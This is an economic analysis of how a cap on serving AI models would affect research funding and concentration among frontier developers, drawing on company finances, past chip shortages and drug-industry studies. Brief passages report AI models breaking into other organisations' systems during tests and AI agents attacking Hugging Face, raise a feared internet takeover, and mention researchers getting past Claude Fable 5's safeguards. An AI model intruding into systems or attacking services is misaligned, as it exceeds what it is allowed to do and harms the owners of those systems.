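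Only Microsoft had cash left over, partly because outside suppliers delivered data-centre capacity late. Alphabet's deficit included a European Union fine of $5.2 billion. Amazon also had a deficit over the full year. Amazon (2026) reports operating cash flow of $168.3 billion and free cash flow of −$42.4 billion for the twelve months to September. Together with the software company Oracle, these four companies spent $556.9 billion on buildings and equipment in the first nine months of 2026 and generated $542.9 billion in operating cash flow, according to a Reuters analysis in Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout* (2026). Their capital spending had not exceeded their operating cash flow since 2011.

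These companies may still be able to afford research despite negative free cash flow. Much of their capital spending is meant for serving future customers, and a cap on serving would remove the reason for it. If Alphabet had halved its capital spending in the third quarter, it would have had about $17 billion left over instead of a $9 billion deficit.

A more serious weakness is that some of the operating cash flow comes from renting out AI capacity. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, earned $17.8 billion of the company's $28.1 billion operating profit in the third quarter. Google Cloud earned $11.1 billion. None of the companies separates AI from ordinary storage, databases and software hosting, so these figures are upper limits on the profit from AI. Meta is much less exposed, because advertising brought in $63.1 billion of its $64.6 billion revenue, according to *Meta-Aktie* (2026).

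The last column of the table shows a deliberately extreme case, in which each company loses all of its cloud revenue but keeps all of its cloud costs. Amazon's other businesses could not quite make up for the loss, but Alphabet, Meta and probably Microsoft would still bring in cash.

The independent developers are large cloud customers, so their financial troubles would also hurt their suppliers. Anthropic's contracts with Google, worth at least $114.5 billion, equal 22 percent of the $514 billion of signed but undelivered business that Google Cloud had in mid-2026. Cape Fear Advisors points out that nearly half of OpenAI's 2025 costs were paid to Microsoft.

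The laboratories themselves cost little by comparison. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 Google DeepMind used the equivalent of about 1.6 million H100s and Meta Superintelligence Labs about 1.0 million. At $2 per chip per hour, that computing power would cost about $28 billion a year for DeepMind, or 16 percent of Alphabet's annualized third-quarter operating cash flow, and about $17 billion a year for Meta's laboratory, or 13 percent of Meta's.

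These numbers are rough, because Epoch AI's range for DeepMind runs from 1.0 million to 2.5 million chips and both laboratories have probably added many since. But even if their computing power cost three times as much, it would take about half of Alphabet's operating cash flow and 40 percent of Meta's. Part of that computing power also goes to serving, which would cost less under a cap.

Amazon and Microsoft develop their own models and own far more chips than those models need, though they are not among the five developers whose computing power Epoch AI tracks.

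### Would shareholders let a parent company go on paying?

Shareholders have recently become less patient. Alphabet's shares fell 12.6 percent on October 29, their largest one-day fall since the company went public. Meta's fell more than 7 percent after its results, according to finanzen.at's *Should Investors Buy the Meta Platforms Dip?* (2026), and Amazon's fell 7 percent. Finance.ua, citing the Financial Times, reports a combined loss in market value of almost $900 billion. AI spending was only one cause. Google's search business had also slowed, and the company admitted that its AI answers did not yet earn as much from advertising as ordinary search links.

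Before these falls, Alphabet and Meta had already redirected money from shareholders to AI by halting share buybacks, and nobody stopped them. The two companies spent $66.5 billion on buybacks in the first nine months of 2025 and nothing in the same months of 2026. Over a full year, the 2025 rate would come to about $89 billion, roughly twice the estimated cost of computing for their two laboratories.

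Meta's shareholders would find that hard anyway, because Mark Zuckerberg controls the company. From January 2027, Meta will be able to raise money without weakening his control by issuing a new class of non-voting shares. But investors don't have to buy them. Finance.ua reports that Meta plans to issue $95 billion of securities and Alphabet $85 billion. Buyers could demand a much lower price if a cap limited what Meta could sell. Zuckerberg's control therefore gives more protection to research that Meta can fund from advertising than to further expansion.

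A cap could even make shareholders more tolerant of spending on a laboratory. S&P Global expects Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX to run cash deficits in 2026 and 2027, and to recover only by 2029. Those deficits would shrink much sooner if the companies stopped building data centres for customers they were not allowed to serve. Spending $28 billion a year on DeepMind would then look small compared with the cash Alphabet could return to shareholders.

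However, those owners might reasonably ask what a better model is for if Alphabet cannot sell much more of it. Meta has an easier answer because its AI mostly pays off by making advertising more effective. If the cap exempted advertising models, Meta would still have a commercial use for much of its research. Google could use better models in search, but only if the cap did not count AI answers as serving.

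Google and Meta would probably keep their laboratories going, perhaps with slower growth. Amazon's shareholders have more reason to object, because a cap would hurt the business that earns most of Amazon's profit.

### Anthropic could last two years or twenty

Anthropic had $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June 2026, according to thezvi. The share sale and private placement in November brought in another $117.6 billion before fees, for a total of about $249 billion. How long this would last without serving revenue depends on what Anthropic has to pay for.

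| What Anthropic pays for | $ billion a year | Years that $249 billion would last |
|---|---|---|
| Research compute at the pace of early 2026 | 12 | 21 |
| All research and administration at that pace (upper estimate) | 23 | 11 |
| Research compute, doubling every year | 12 in the first year | 4.4 |
| Broadcom, Google, Amazon and Microsoft contracts at full cost | 66 | 3.8 |
| The same contracts and SpaceXAI's | 103 | 2.4 |

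The 21-year figure assumes that Anthropic can limit its purchases to the amount of computing power its researchers used in early 2026. The 2.4-year figure assumes it must pay for everything in its five largest contracts, most of which it ordered because it expected to serve far more customers.

The contracts take time to reach their full cost, but this hardly changes the result. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the year to September 2027 and an average of about $117 billion a year from then until the end of 2030. On that schedule, $249 billion would run out in the spring of 2029. If Anthropic paid Broadcom $42 billion of its rent in convertible notes, as it may, the money would last about four months longer.

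Much of the disagreement about an inference cap depends on which of these bills Anthropic would have to pay. If it could get out of the contracts, it would not need any customers for decades, and the rationing prediction would hold. Otherwise, losing all serving revenue would end its research within three years, as the starvation prediction implies.

Until the money ran out, however, Anthropic's researchers could use the extra chips. A cap intended to slow research in the next two years would therefore speed it up at Anthropic, and a collapse would follow. Without the contracts, research could continue at the 2026 level for much longer.

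Lawmakers could write the cap so that it excuses developers from paying for capacity they are no longer allowed to use for customers, which would preserve the developers' savings and pass the losses to data-centre owners and their lenders. Even without this provision, suppliers might accept lower payments, since a bankrupt Anthropic would pay them little and other developers under the same cap would not need the chips for serving either. Google might be less willing to do this than a supplier without its own AI lab, because it could give the chips to DeepMind.

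The 21-year figure also overstates how long Anthropic could stay at the frontier. Its research spending grew about fivefold in the year to mid-2026, and its competitors are growing quickly too. If its spending on research compute doubled each year, the savings would last only 4.4 years, even without any unwanted contracts. They would last two decades only if Anthropic stopped expanding, and by then it would be far behind Google unless Google had stopped too.

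Some revenue would help greatly. In the earlier example, a cap froze Anthropic's revenue at $81 billion a year. After partner fees and marketing, Anthropic was $37 billion a year short of what the five contracts cost. Its savings could cover that shortfall for almost seven years, not counting salaries and smaller contracts.

New shareholders could not easily force Anthropic to return the money instead. According to thezvi, the founders jointly hold a special share that carries 50.1 percent of the votes on ordinary matters, however many new shares Anthropic issues.

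### OpenAI has less money and larger losses

OpenAI took in about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and had an operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*. The Financial Times calculated a loss of $13.5 billion by including $2.6 billion of share-based pay. *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026) compares that larger loss with Anthropic's $567 million.

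OpenAI's costs, excluding stock compensation, were therefore about $21 billion in the quarter, a rate of $84 billion a year. It had more than $100 billion in cash in the autumn. If all revenue stopped and costs continued at that rate, $100 billion would last about 14 months. The $15 billion that OpenAI raised in November would add about two months, unless the cash figure already includes it.

If OpenAI stopped serving its models, it would no longer need the chips that run ChatGPT, more than 90% of whose users pay nothing. Epoch AI estimated that research compute took half of OpenAI's computing budget in 2025. If OpenAI kept only its research compute, and this took the same share of the $50 billion budget planned for 2026, it would spend about $25 billion a year on computing. At that rate, $100 billion would last four years, or less after paying salaries.

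OpenAI's plans for 2027 make it much more dependent on customers. It expects $105 billion of revenue and $40 billion of cash burn that year, which implies spending of about $145 billion. Its savings would cover the $40 billion shortfall for two and a half years if sales arrive as planned, but would last only eight months if it spent the same amount with no revenue.

OpenAI also had to wait for its reserves to arrive. Arab 48's *تمويل جديد لـ"أوبن إيه آي" بقيمة 11 مليار دولار* (2026) reports that the $122 billion round of March 2026 consisted of commitments rather than cash, and that SoftBank paid the last $10 billion of a $30 billion investment only in October. If a cap came into force after an investor had committed money but before it had paid, the investor would have reason to try to withdraw.

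SoftBank has invested a total of $64.6 billion in OpenAI for about 13 percent of the company. SoftBank might invest more to protect that stake, but it might also have reached its limit. The $15 billion that OpenAI raised in November would cover about four months of its 2026 cash burn.

### SpaceXAI lives partly on its competitors' sales

SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, belongs to SpaceX, the rocket and satellite company that went public in June 2026. SpaceX made its first operating profit as a public company in the third quarter, and its AI revenue overtook that of Starlink, its satellite internet service (Gerut 2026, *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*).

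Most of that $7.6 billion in AI revenue came from renting computing capacity to developers such as Anthropic, Google and Reflection AI, according to KSL's *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges*. Little came from SpaceXAI's own models. The AI business made an operating profit of $431 million, after a loss of $1.7 billion a year earlier, according to The Business Times' *SpaceX profit beats estimates on 161% revenue jump*.

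A cap on serving could therefore hurt SpaceX through its tenants. At full delivery, Anthropic would pay SpaceX about $9.3 billion a quarter, more than SpaceX's whole AI business now takes in. If a cap left Anthropic with more chips than it needed, it would probably cancel this contract first. SpaceX would lose the rent but could use the returned chips to train its own Grok models.

Starlink would then have to pay for more of the research. It earned an operating profit of $2.4 billion in the third quarter, according to Gulf News' *SpaceX revenue surges 161% to $14.6 billion in Q3*, while SpaceX spent $16.4 billion on AI buildings and equipment. Starlink's profit is far too small to cover that spending, but at that rate it would earn about $9.6 billion a year. Renting the computing power that SpaceXAI itself had at the end of 2025 would cost slightly more, about $11 billion a year at $2 per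 chip per hour.

SpaceX could thus probably continue research on the scale of 2025 without outside capital, at least until its chips wore out, but it could not carry out its present plans that way. Finance.ua reports that the company intends to invest $278 billion in 2027, more than three times the $88.1 billion planned for 2026. No business it owns earns close to that much, so it would have to raise most of the money from investors who expect somebody to use the data centres.

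### Laboratories with almost nothing to sell

A few developers have never relied on customers. The best known is Safe Superintelligence, which former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024 to build a superintelligent system without selling other products first. By 2025 it had raised about $3 billion.

A cap on serving would take no revenue from Safe Superintelligence, and falling chip rents would let it rent more computing power with the same money. It can also use every chip for research, while OpenAI devoted only about half of its computing power to research in 2025. But its $3 billion would have paid for only three months of Anthropic's research compute in early 2026. Safe Superintelligence could keep working under a cap, but it would need much more money or a much cheaper method to match the largest developers.

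The company's investors also care about serving revenue. They presumably expect to earn their money back when the company eventually sells something, and a permanent cap would limit how much it could sell. A temporary cap would matter little to them if it expired before the company had anything to sell.

### Chinese developers are shorter of chips than of money

China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to the careers and research organisation 80,000 Hours, partly because most of them let anyone download their best models for free. This means they have much less serving revenue to lose.

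ByteDance can draw on advertising revenue from TikTok and its other apps. Alibaba can draw on online shopping, although it also has a cloud business that a cap would affect. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, High-Flyer, which paid for its early research. In October 2026, DeepSeek was close to raising $12 billion from investors, according to Nairametrics. That would pay for about a year of research compute at the rate Anthropic was spending in early 2026.

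DeepSeek has a reputation for needing far less than that. It said that training the model that made it famous cost about $6 million, but this figure covers only the final training run, not the experiments before it.

Z.ai and MiniMax are in a weaker position. Their gross profit covers at most about a tenth of their research compute, and neither has a wealthy parent company. A cap would cost them little directly, but they would have to persuade investors to keep funding losses despite weaker growth prospects. Z.ai might get help from the state, since investment funds owned by Hangzhou and other Chinese cities bought shares in it before it listed. A government that considers AI important for national power may pay for research that no private investor would fund.

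Governments elsewhere have also invested in frontier developers. MGX, an investment company from the United Arab Emirates, took part in OpenAI's latest funding round, and the Saudi company Humain put $3 billion into xAI in February 2026.

ByteDance and Alibaba do not need to sell chatbot subscriptions to pay for research. Access to American chips limits them more than money does. According to the newsletter ChinaTalk, they asked the US government for permission to buy 1.12 million of Nvidia's H200s for data centres in Southeast Asia, but officials returned the applications without acting on them. At an assumed $30,000 per chip, the order would have cost about $34 billion.

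In November 2026 the US government also began to restrict the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips provide about a fifth of China's AI computing power and a third of what it can use to train the most advanced models, but warns that these numbers are illustrative.

A worldwide cap on serving could help a developer that is short of chips. ByteDance's chatbot, for example, has about 380 million monthly users. If the cap forced every developer to serve fewer people, ByteDance could move some of its chips to research without losing those users to a competitor. It would gain less if it already planned to prioritize research.

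A cap could also make it harder for Chinese developers to copy American models. They send a model such as Claude millions of questions and train their own models on the answers, a practice called distillation. Anthropic says Alibaba exchanged more than 151 million messages with Claude in three months. 80,000 Hours reports that Chinese models are about six and a half months behind American ones, though their computing power alone would put them about 13 months behind. It also cites an estimate by IFP that distillation closes roughly half the gap between American and Chinese models.

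If a cap made Claude scarcer and more expensive, distillation would cost more but would probably not stop, because a developer that can train a whole model on Claude's answers should be willing to pay more for them than an ordinary customer. Stricter checks on buyers would hinder distillation more than a price rise would, and Anthropic would lose little by turning away suspicious buyers if it had more customers than it could serve.

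### Would fewer companies train frontier models?

An inference cap would take revenue from every developer, but some need it much more than others. OpenAI would run short of money first, then perhaps Anthropic, while Google and Meta could keep training. The argument that a cap concentrates frontier training depends on this difference.

OpenAI and Anthropic used about 48 percent of the computing power that Epoch AI attributes to the five leading developers at the end of 2025. If both stopped training and nobody took over their chips, Google DeepMind's share would rise from 26 to 50 percent.

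OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing capacity from Microsoft, Amazon and Google, so if a developer stopped paying rent, these competitors would take over the chips it had been using. Many of its researchers would probably move to them too, since few other employers could offer as many chips.

How likely this is depends on the design of the cap. With free quotas and a price elasticity near one, Anthropic's gross profit would hardly fall, and the company would have no more reason to leave the frontier than it has today. An auction or price controls would take that profit away. Google and Meta could survive either, so these designs favour companies with other sources of income, though lawmakers might choose them for different reasons.

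How long the cap lasts also matters. Anthropic's savings would outlast a two-year cap even if the company earned nothing and kept paying all its bills. OpenAI could get through two years only by cutting costs heavily or finding new investors. A permanent cap would be much more dangerous to both companies.

Even a permanent cap might leave more laboratories than we would expect from these sums. Google and Amazon own shares in Anthropic, and Microsoft and SoftBank have large stakes in OpenAI. They might prefer to rescue these companies rather than lose an investment and a customer. The laboratories would survive, but they would depend on owners with their own interests, much as DeepMind depends on Google.

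If a cap reduced the demand for serving, chips could become cheaper, which could also let new developers enter the field. A laboratory such as Safe Superintelligence could rent more computing power with the same money. This would help most if training were becoming cheaper. While the leaders are spending tens of billions of dollars a year, a discount on chips would not bring a company with $3 billion close to them.

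Some concentration would probably happen even without a cap. Costs are rising so quickly that Z.ai and MiniMax may fall behind regardless of what governments do, and OpenAI already needs new capital regularly. A lasting cap with an auction or price controls would speed up concentration considerably. Amazon and Microsoft could become frontier developers by using the chips they had previously rented to developers that failed, so the number of independent developers would probably fall more than the total.

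## What has happened to research when sales or serving capacity fell short?

No government has tried an inference cap, so the nearest evidence comes from AI developers that ran short of chips and from other industries. The AI developers mostly restricted customers' access and carried on with research. But their revenue was growing at the time, so these episodes are weak evidence about a developer that loses income for years. In other industries, young companies cut research when money ran short, and drug companies developed fewer drugs when they expected smaller sales, though estimates of how many fewer differ greatly.

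### Anthropic limited its customers before its researchers

Anthropic has been short of chips for almost two years. In January 2025, Amodei said that a surge of users over the previous three months had stretched the company's computing power to the limit, according to Ferra.ru. Anthropic described the same problem in its October 2026 filing. Yet by Tom's Hardware's figures, serving paying customers accounted for only about a fifth of the $6.6 billion increase in Anthropic's computing bill between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026.

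This choice probably reduced Anthropic's sales. In the first half of 2026 it earned $6.84 for each dollar of serving cost. Even if the customers it could not serve had paid only a quarter as much per chip, moving $1 billion of computing from research to those customers would have brought in $1.7 billion, or about $1.4 billion after partner fees and marketing. Anthropic had to pay for the chips either way, so keeping them on research would have meant giving up that income. The real amount is unknown, because Anthropic does not disclose how much demand it left unmet, and developers cannot always switch chips between uses at short notice.

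The research may have been the better investment even commercially. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that more than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old. Without new models, Anthropic might have lost existing customers. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, from the newsletter thezvi, interprets the filing as a claim that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless its models learn to improve themselves.

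Anthropic's behaviour during the shortage is consistent with a company that would do research regardless of its sales, and also with one that does research to win future sales. Only the second kind would have reason to cut research under a lasting cap. The behaviour therefore supports the rationing prediction more for a short cap than for a permanent one.

Anthropic could also buy more computing power for its customers, which a cap would prevent, and it did so at high short-term prices. It has started to install chips from suppliers such as Broadcom in data centres that it rents, instead of relying only on cloud companies, according to Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon*.

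### Usage limits, closed products and suspended sales

Anthropic rations Claude mainly through usage limits. In August 2025 it added weekly limits to its subscriptions, which it expected to affect fewer than 5 percent of subscribers. The technology analyst Nick Patience cites a November 2026 survey by the research firm Futurum, in which 62 percent of companies using Claude said that limits had slowed or blocked their work in the previous 30 days. The figure was 37 percent for ChatGPT and 32 percent for Google's Gemini.

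That gap is consistent with Anthropic reserving more of its chips for research than its competitors do. However, the survey counts ordinary plan allowances as well as capacity limits, so a company on a cheap subscription could have used up its allowance even if Anthropic had chips to spare.

OpenAI has at least once taken chips from research to serve customers. In March 2025, a new image generator in ChatGPT became so popular that the company had to limit how many images people could make. Sam Altman later said in an interview that OpenAI had also temporarily borrowed computing power from its researchers and slowed down some other features. OpenAI has not disclosed how many chips it moved or whether this delayed any model. It released its next major reasoning model, o3, in April.

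When the launch of GPT-5 strained OpenAI's computing capacity in August 2025, Altman published an order of priority. Existing paying users of ChatGPT came first, followed by software developers up to the capacity OpenAI had already set aside for them, then improvements to the free version, and finally new demand from developers. He did not mention research, so the list does not show whether it ranked above or below these customers. He did say that OpenAI would roughly double its computing capacity within five months, which made the shortage easier to resolve.

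In 2026, OpenAI closed its video generator, Sora. In *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*, Jacobs presents the closure as a response to the cost of building and running AI models. Around the same time, OpenAI's leaders said the company would focus more on its core products, particularly those for software developers and businesses. Closing Sora freed the chips that had served its users, but it probably reduced research on video, because OpenAI no longer had a video product to improve. OpenAI's overall spending continued to rise, so a developer under financial pressure may narrow its research before it reduces the total.

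Chinese developers, which have fewer chips, sometimes stopped or limited sales. In February 2025, DeepSeek stopped accepting new payments from software developers because its servers were overloaded. It resumed about three weeks later and then offered discounts of up to 75 percent at night in China, when more of its chips would otherwise have been idle. In January 2026, Z.ai cut daily sales of its subscription for programmers to a fifth of their previous level. The next month it raised the price by at least 30 percent.

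Both companies soon released better models, DeepSeek in March 2025 and Z.ai in February 2026. This is only weak evidence that they protected research, since they must have done most of the work on those models before or during the shortage. Neither company has published how it divided its chips in those months.

In all these cases, the developer had more customers than it could serve. Anthropic came closer to a sales shortfall in the third quarter of 2026, when its growth slowed sharply, but its computing bill still rose about 75% from the previous quarter. About half of that bill was for short-term purchases, so Anthropic was still adding chips as growth slowed. It has not disclosed how many went to research. If slower growth leads to smaller long-term orders, the effect will appear in 2027 or 2028.

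### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, Anthropic had to stop selling its most capable public model, Claude Fable 5, for about 18 days. It had released the model on June 9. Three days later, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5, after researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It restored Fable 5 on July 1.

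Anthropic's revenue kept growing despite the suspension. Its main source of revenue, the programming tool Claude Code, ran on models the order did not cover, according to Exame's *Crise com governo dos EUA já mexeu no valuation pré-IPO da Anthropic* (2026). International Business Times' *Anthropic's Priciest AI Model Struggles for Adoption as Cheaper Rivals Gain Ground* reports that Anthropic's run rate rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in July. That is an increase of about $300 million a day. Before the suspension, the forecasting firm FutureSearch had put the pace at $96 million a day.

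Some investors had hoped the run rate would pass $80 billion in July. The suspension may have contributed to the shortfall, but Fable 5's high price and competition from cheaper models may have contributed too.

A rough upper estimate of the sales Anthropic lost to the suspension is about $300 million. More than two months after its release, Fable 5 accounted for about 11 percent of American businesses' spending on Anthropic, according to data from 70,000 companies collected by the payments firm Ramp. The estimate assumes that Fable 5 would have had the same share in June and that customers bought nothing else in its place. The loss would be 2.6 percent of Anthropic's second-quarter revenue, which Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* puts at $11.6 billion, and would have paid for about nine days of the company's research compute.

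The true loss was probably smaller, because many customers could switch to another Claude model. Subscribers would not have paid extra for Fable 5 until after June 22, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5*. Anthropic could also use the chips that had run Fable 5 to serve other customers, whose demand it had not been able to meet fully.

No published account links the suspension to a delay in training. The suspension may have hindered research in another way, because the order also applied to Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026). Researchers who could not use the company's best models would have had to work with weaker ones.

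Anthropic interrupted training in 2026 because of security concerns rather than lost sales. The Indian Express reports that it delayed the start of training for an advanced model by more than a month to improve protection against theft. The company also suspended some higher-risk training exercises after its models broke into other organisations' computer systems during tests.

Investors mostly treated the suspension as temporary. On Hyperliquid, a cryptocurrency exchange, a contract that tracked Anthropic's expected share price fell 3.7 percent over the weekend after the order. Traders held only about $8.6 million of these contracts, so the price is weak evidence of what large investors thought. While Fable 5 was still unavailable, FutureSearch lowered its estimate of the chance that Anthropic would list before May 21, 2027 from 88 to 78 percent, but kept its median date for the IPO in mid-December.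 Anthropic listed in November.

Fortune (2026) suggested that OpenAI might hesitate to release its next model because a similar order could cost it billions of dollars in revenue. A developer that delays a release can continue its research, but it has to wait longer to earn back what it spent.

Anthropic rationed Fable 5 when the model returned. According to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5*, subscribers could initially use up to half of their weekly allowance on the model, after which Anthropic planned to charge for it separately.

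An inference cap would be a harsher test than the suspension. Anthropic lost one new product for less than three weeks and could sell its customers another product instead. A cap on total serving would leave it with no substitute to sell, and if the cap were permanent, investors would have no date by which to expect a recovery.

### Cash flow and research in other industries

Economists have studied much longer periods in which companies earned less than they needed. Outsiders find it hard to judge a research project, and a failed one leaves little for a lender to sell, so companies may have to pay for research from their own earnings. Their research spending may then depend on how much they earn that year as well as on their prospects.

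Fazzari, Hubbard and Petersen (1988), in *Financing Constraints and Corporate Investment*, tested this idea on more than 400 American manufacturers between 1970 and 1984. They looked at investment in buildings and equipment rather than research, and estimated an equation of roughly this form:

investment / capital = *a* + *b* × *Q* + *c* × (cash flow / capital)

*Q* compares a company's stock-market value with the cost of replacing its assets, and is used here to measure its prospects. The number *c* measures how much investment rises with each extra dollar of cash flow when prospects are the same. It was 0.46 for companies that paid almost no dividends, meaning they invested 46 cents more for each extra dollar, and 0.23 for those that paid the most.

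Fazzari and colleagues reasoned that a company paying large dividends can cut them when earnings fall, while one that pays none has to cut investment or find outside money. Alphabet and Meta did something similar when they stopped buying back shares so they could spend more on AI, but OpenAI and Anthropic have no dividends or buybacks to cut.

Kaplan and Zingales (1997) challenged this interpretation in *Do Investment-Cash Flow Sensitivities Provide Useful Measures of Financing Constraints?* They read the annual reports of the 49 companies that had paid the least in dividends to see whether the companies had been short of money. In 85 percent of the company-years, they found no sign that the company had been unable to invest more. Investment followed cash flow most closely at the companies with the most money available. The value of *c* was about 0.70 at companies that were never short of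 money and 0.34 at those that probably were at some point.

The likely reason is that managers also learn from good earnings that their business has better prospects than they had thought, and stock prices reflect those prospects poorly. The same problem arises with Anthropic. Its revenue and research spending rose sharply together, but this doesn't show that the revenue made the research possible, because the company still had most of the money it had ever raised. Fast sales growth may instead have convinced Anthropic and its competitors that more research would be profitable.

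In a 2000 reply, Fazzari, Hubbard and Petersen argued that large savings do not prove that a company can easily raise money. It may be saving because it expects to have trouble raising more later. OpenAI and Anthropic may be holding so much cash for this reason, given how much computing power they have ordered.

*Financing Innovation and Growth* (Brown, Fazzari and Petersen, 2009) tracked research spending at 1,347 listed American companies in seven high-technology industries from 1990 to 2004. Research financed by American industry rose from about 1.4 percent of GDP in 1994 to 1.9 percent in 2000 and then fell. At companies that had been listed for 15 years or less, research spending rose and fell with cash flow and with money from selling shares, but neither had a significant effect at companies that had been listed for longer.

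By their estimates, changes in the supply of money to young companies could explain most of the boom in research and the decline that followed. This is the best evidence from outside AI for the starvation prediction. Young companies had little debt, so they had few other sources of money when both earnings and share sales fell. A lasting inference cap could likewise reduce OpenAI's income and its ability to sell shares at the same time, because both depend on what customers are expected to pay.

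Google resembles the mature companies in this study. Meta, which went public in 2012, would still narrowly qualify as young, but its advertising business gives it far more cash than its AI research needs. Age is therefore best treated as a rough sign of how much money a company has, and the results fit OpenAI and Anthropic better than they fit Meta.

Savings can delay the effect of lost income on research. *Cash Holdings and R&D Smoothing* (Brown and Petersen, 2011) estimates that young companies reduced the swings in their research spending by about three quarters by drawing on their savings during the stock market's rise and fall between 1998 and 2002. Anthropic could sustain its research from savings for several years, and OpenAI for a shorter time.

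### Expected sales and new drugs

Drug companies provide a better test of how expected sales affect research. They spend heavily for years before they can sell anything, and economists can count the new drugs that result. But a good new drug also creates a market, so a large market may be a result of research as well as a cause of it.

Acemoglu and Linn (2004), in *Market Size in Innovation*, avoided this problem by using changes in the ages and incomes of the American population. For example, as the baby boomers reached middle age, the market for drugs that middle-aged people use grew for reasons unrelated to research. A 1 percent larger potential market for a type of drug led to roughly 4 percent more new non-generic drugs of that type.

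Dubois, de Mouzon and colleagues (2015) found a much smaller effect in *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation*. They used sales in 14 countries from 1997 to 2007 and estimated that 1 percent more expected revenue leads to 0.23 percent more new drugs. On average, drug companies needed an extra $2.5 billion of expected revenue for each additional new drug. That is plausible, since developing a drug cost around $1 billion by estimates at the time, and making and distributing it took about half of the revenue.

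These two results give very different predictions when applied to AI. If a cap halved a developer's expected revenue, the developer would produce 15 percent fewer new models by Dubois and colleagues' estimate and 94 percent fewer by Acemoglu and Linn's. The 94 percent figure is not credible, because a halving is far outside the gradual population changes that Acemoglu and Linn studied. If the cap instead halved the quantity sold, revenue would fall by 29 percent at a price elasticity of 2, and Dubois and colleagues' estimate implies about 8 percent fewer new models.

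Both studies also compare different types of drugs, so some of the effect may come from companies moving research to more profitable types without changing how much they do in total. An AI developer under a cap on all serving would have fewer profitable uses to move to, though it could shift research toward advertising or automating its own work if the cap did not cover those.

The US Congressional Budget Office (2021) used a simulation to estimate how lower drug prices would affect the number of new drugs. In its model, a company decides before each of three stages of human trials whether the drug's expected earnings justify the cost of continuing. The office assumed a policy that reduced expected returns by 15 to 25 percent for the most profitable fifth of drugs. The simulated number of new drugs fell by 0.5 percent on average in the first decade but by 8 percent in the third.

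The effect grows slowly because a company has already spent most of a drug's cost by the time the drug reaches its last trial. The company will usually finish that drug even if it expects to earn less than planned, but it will start fewer new projects. For the milder price controls that Congress passed in 2022, the office estimated a loss of 13 out of about 1,300 new drugs over thirty years, only one of them in the first decade. These estimates come from a model, and nobody can yet check them against thirty years of experience.

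### Why AI research may react differently

AI developers would react much faster than drug companies. A drug takes about a decade to develop, while Anthropic's newest models account for most of its revenue within months of release. The slowest part of AI research is the supply of computing power, which Anthropic typically orders 12 to 18 months ahead. A permanent cap might leave research unharmed for a year or two and then reduce it, as developers order less computing power. Anyone who looked only at the first year could easily conclude that the cap had no effect.

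Patents protect a new drug from copies for years, so a drug company that stops research can keep earning money from its existing products for a long time. An AI developer has no such protection. Yeni Şafak, citing Epoch AI, reports that open models trail closed ones by only about four months. It also cites the investment research firm Morningstar, which found that the price of processing text with AI fell by 97 percent between the end of 2024 and the autumn of 2026.

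Quick imitation and falling prices lower what a developer can earn from each new model, which makes research less attractive. But a developer that stops training also soon loses its existing customers, so it should be more reluctant than a drug company to save money by cutting research.

Most companies spend their research budgets largely on people. Researchers who are laid off take their knowledge with them, so companies try to keep research steady when money is short. Anthropic spends at least half of its research budget on computing, and its long contracts make much of that budget harder to cut than salaries. If it rented chips by the hour instead, it could stop renting and start again later without losing knowledge.

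A cap on serving would free up chips for research, whereas a drug company gains no laboratories when its sales halve. The studies of other industries therefore probably overstate how quickly a cap would reduce research compute, even if their findings about research budgets are right.

AI developers can also borrow more easily than most companies that depend on research, because lenders can lease the chips to someone else if a developer stops paying. However, a cap would make it harder to find other companies to lease them.

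Investors in AI may also care less about ordinary sales than investors in drugs do. Accel has invested close to $1 billion in Anthropic, and Miles Clements, a partner at the firm, thinks most customers don't need the most capable models. According to International Business Times, he expects those models to serve mainly as showcases, and to matter because they advance long-term goals such as curing diseases and attract talented researchers. An investor with this view could keep funding frontier research even if a cap kept the resulting models from reaching many customers.

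But Accel's investment still depends on Anthropic earning money from its other models, which a cap would also restrict. Investors betting on a race may stop funding a developer altogether if it falls behind, whereas a drug investor would just invest less if the market were smaller. In the late 1990s, investors also funded young technology companies with little revenue because they expected a few of them to win very large markets. Some did, but after share prices collapsed in 2000, many others could no longer raise money for research.

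## Why do some count lower serving revenue as a safety benefit, and what do others reply?

Some people who fear advanced AI would welcome a fall in serving revenue, because they expect it to slow research that they consider too fast to be safe. Their argument has four steps:

1. Frontier research at its present speed is dangerous, because developers make AI systems more capable faster than anyone learns to control them.
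2. Customers' payments, and investors' hopes of larger payments later, fund much of that research.
3. Lower revenue would therefore slow the research.
4. Researchers and lawmakers would use the extra time to make AI safer.

Amodei (2026), who heads one of the companies that would lose revenue, agrees with the first step of this argument and largely with the last. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he warns that AI has begun to speed up its own development. He fears that within 6 to 12 months, a group of AI agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the internet. He argues that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the danger if developers spent it on alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because researchers could not have learned much about dangerous models from the weak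 ones available then.

But Amodei wants companies and governments to agree on a slower pace, which he thinks they could do without giving up their commercial advantage. He does not want developers to lose their customers.

### Cancelled subscriptions

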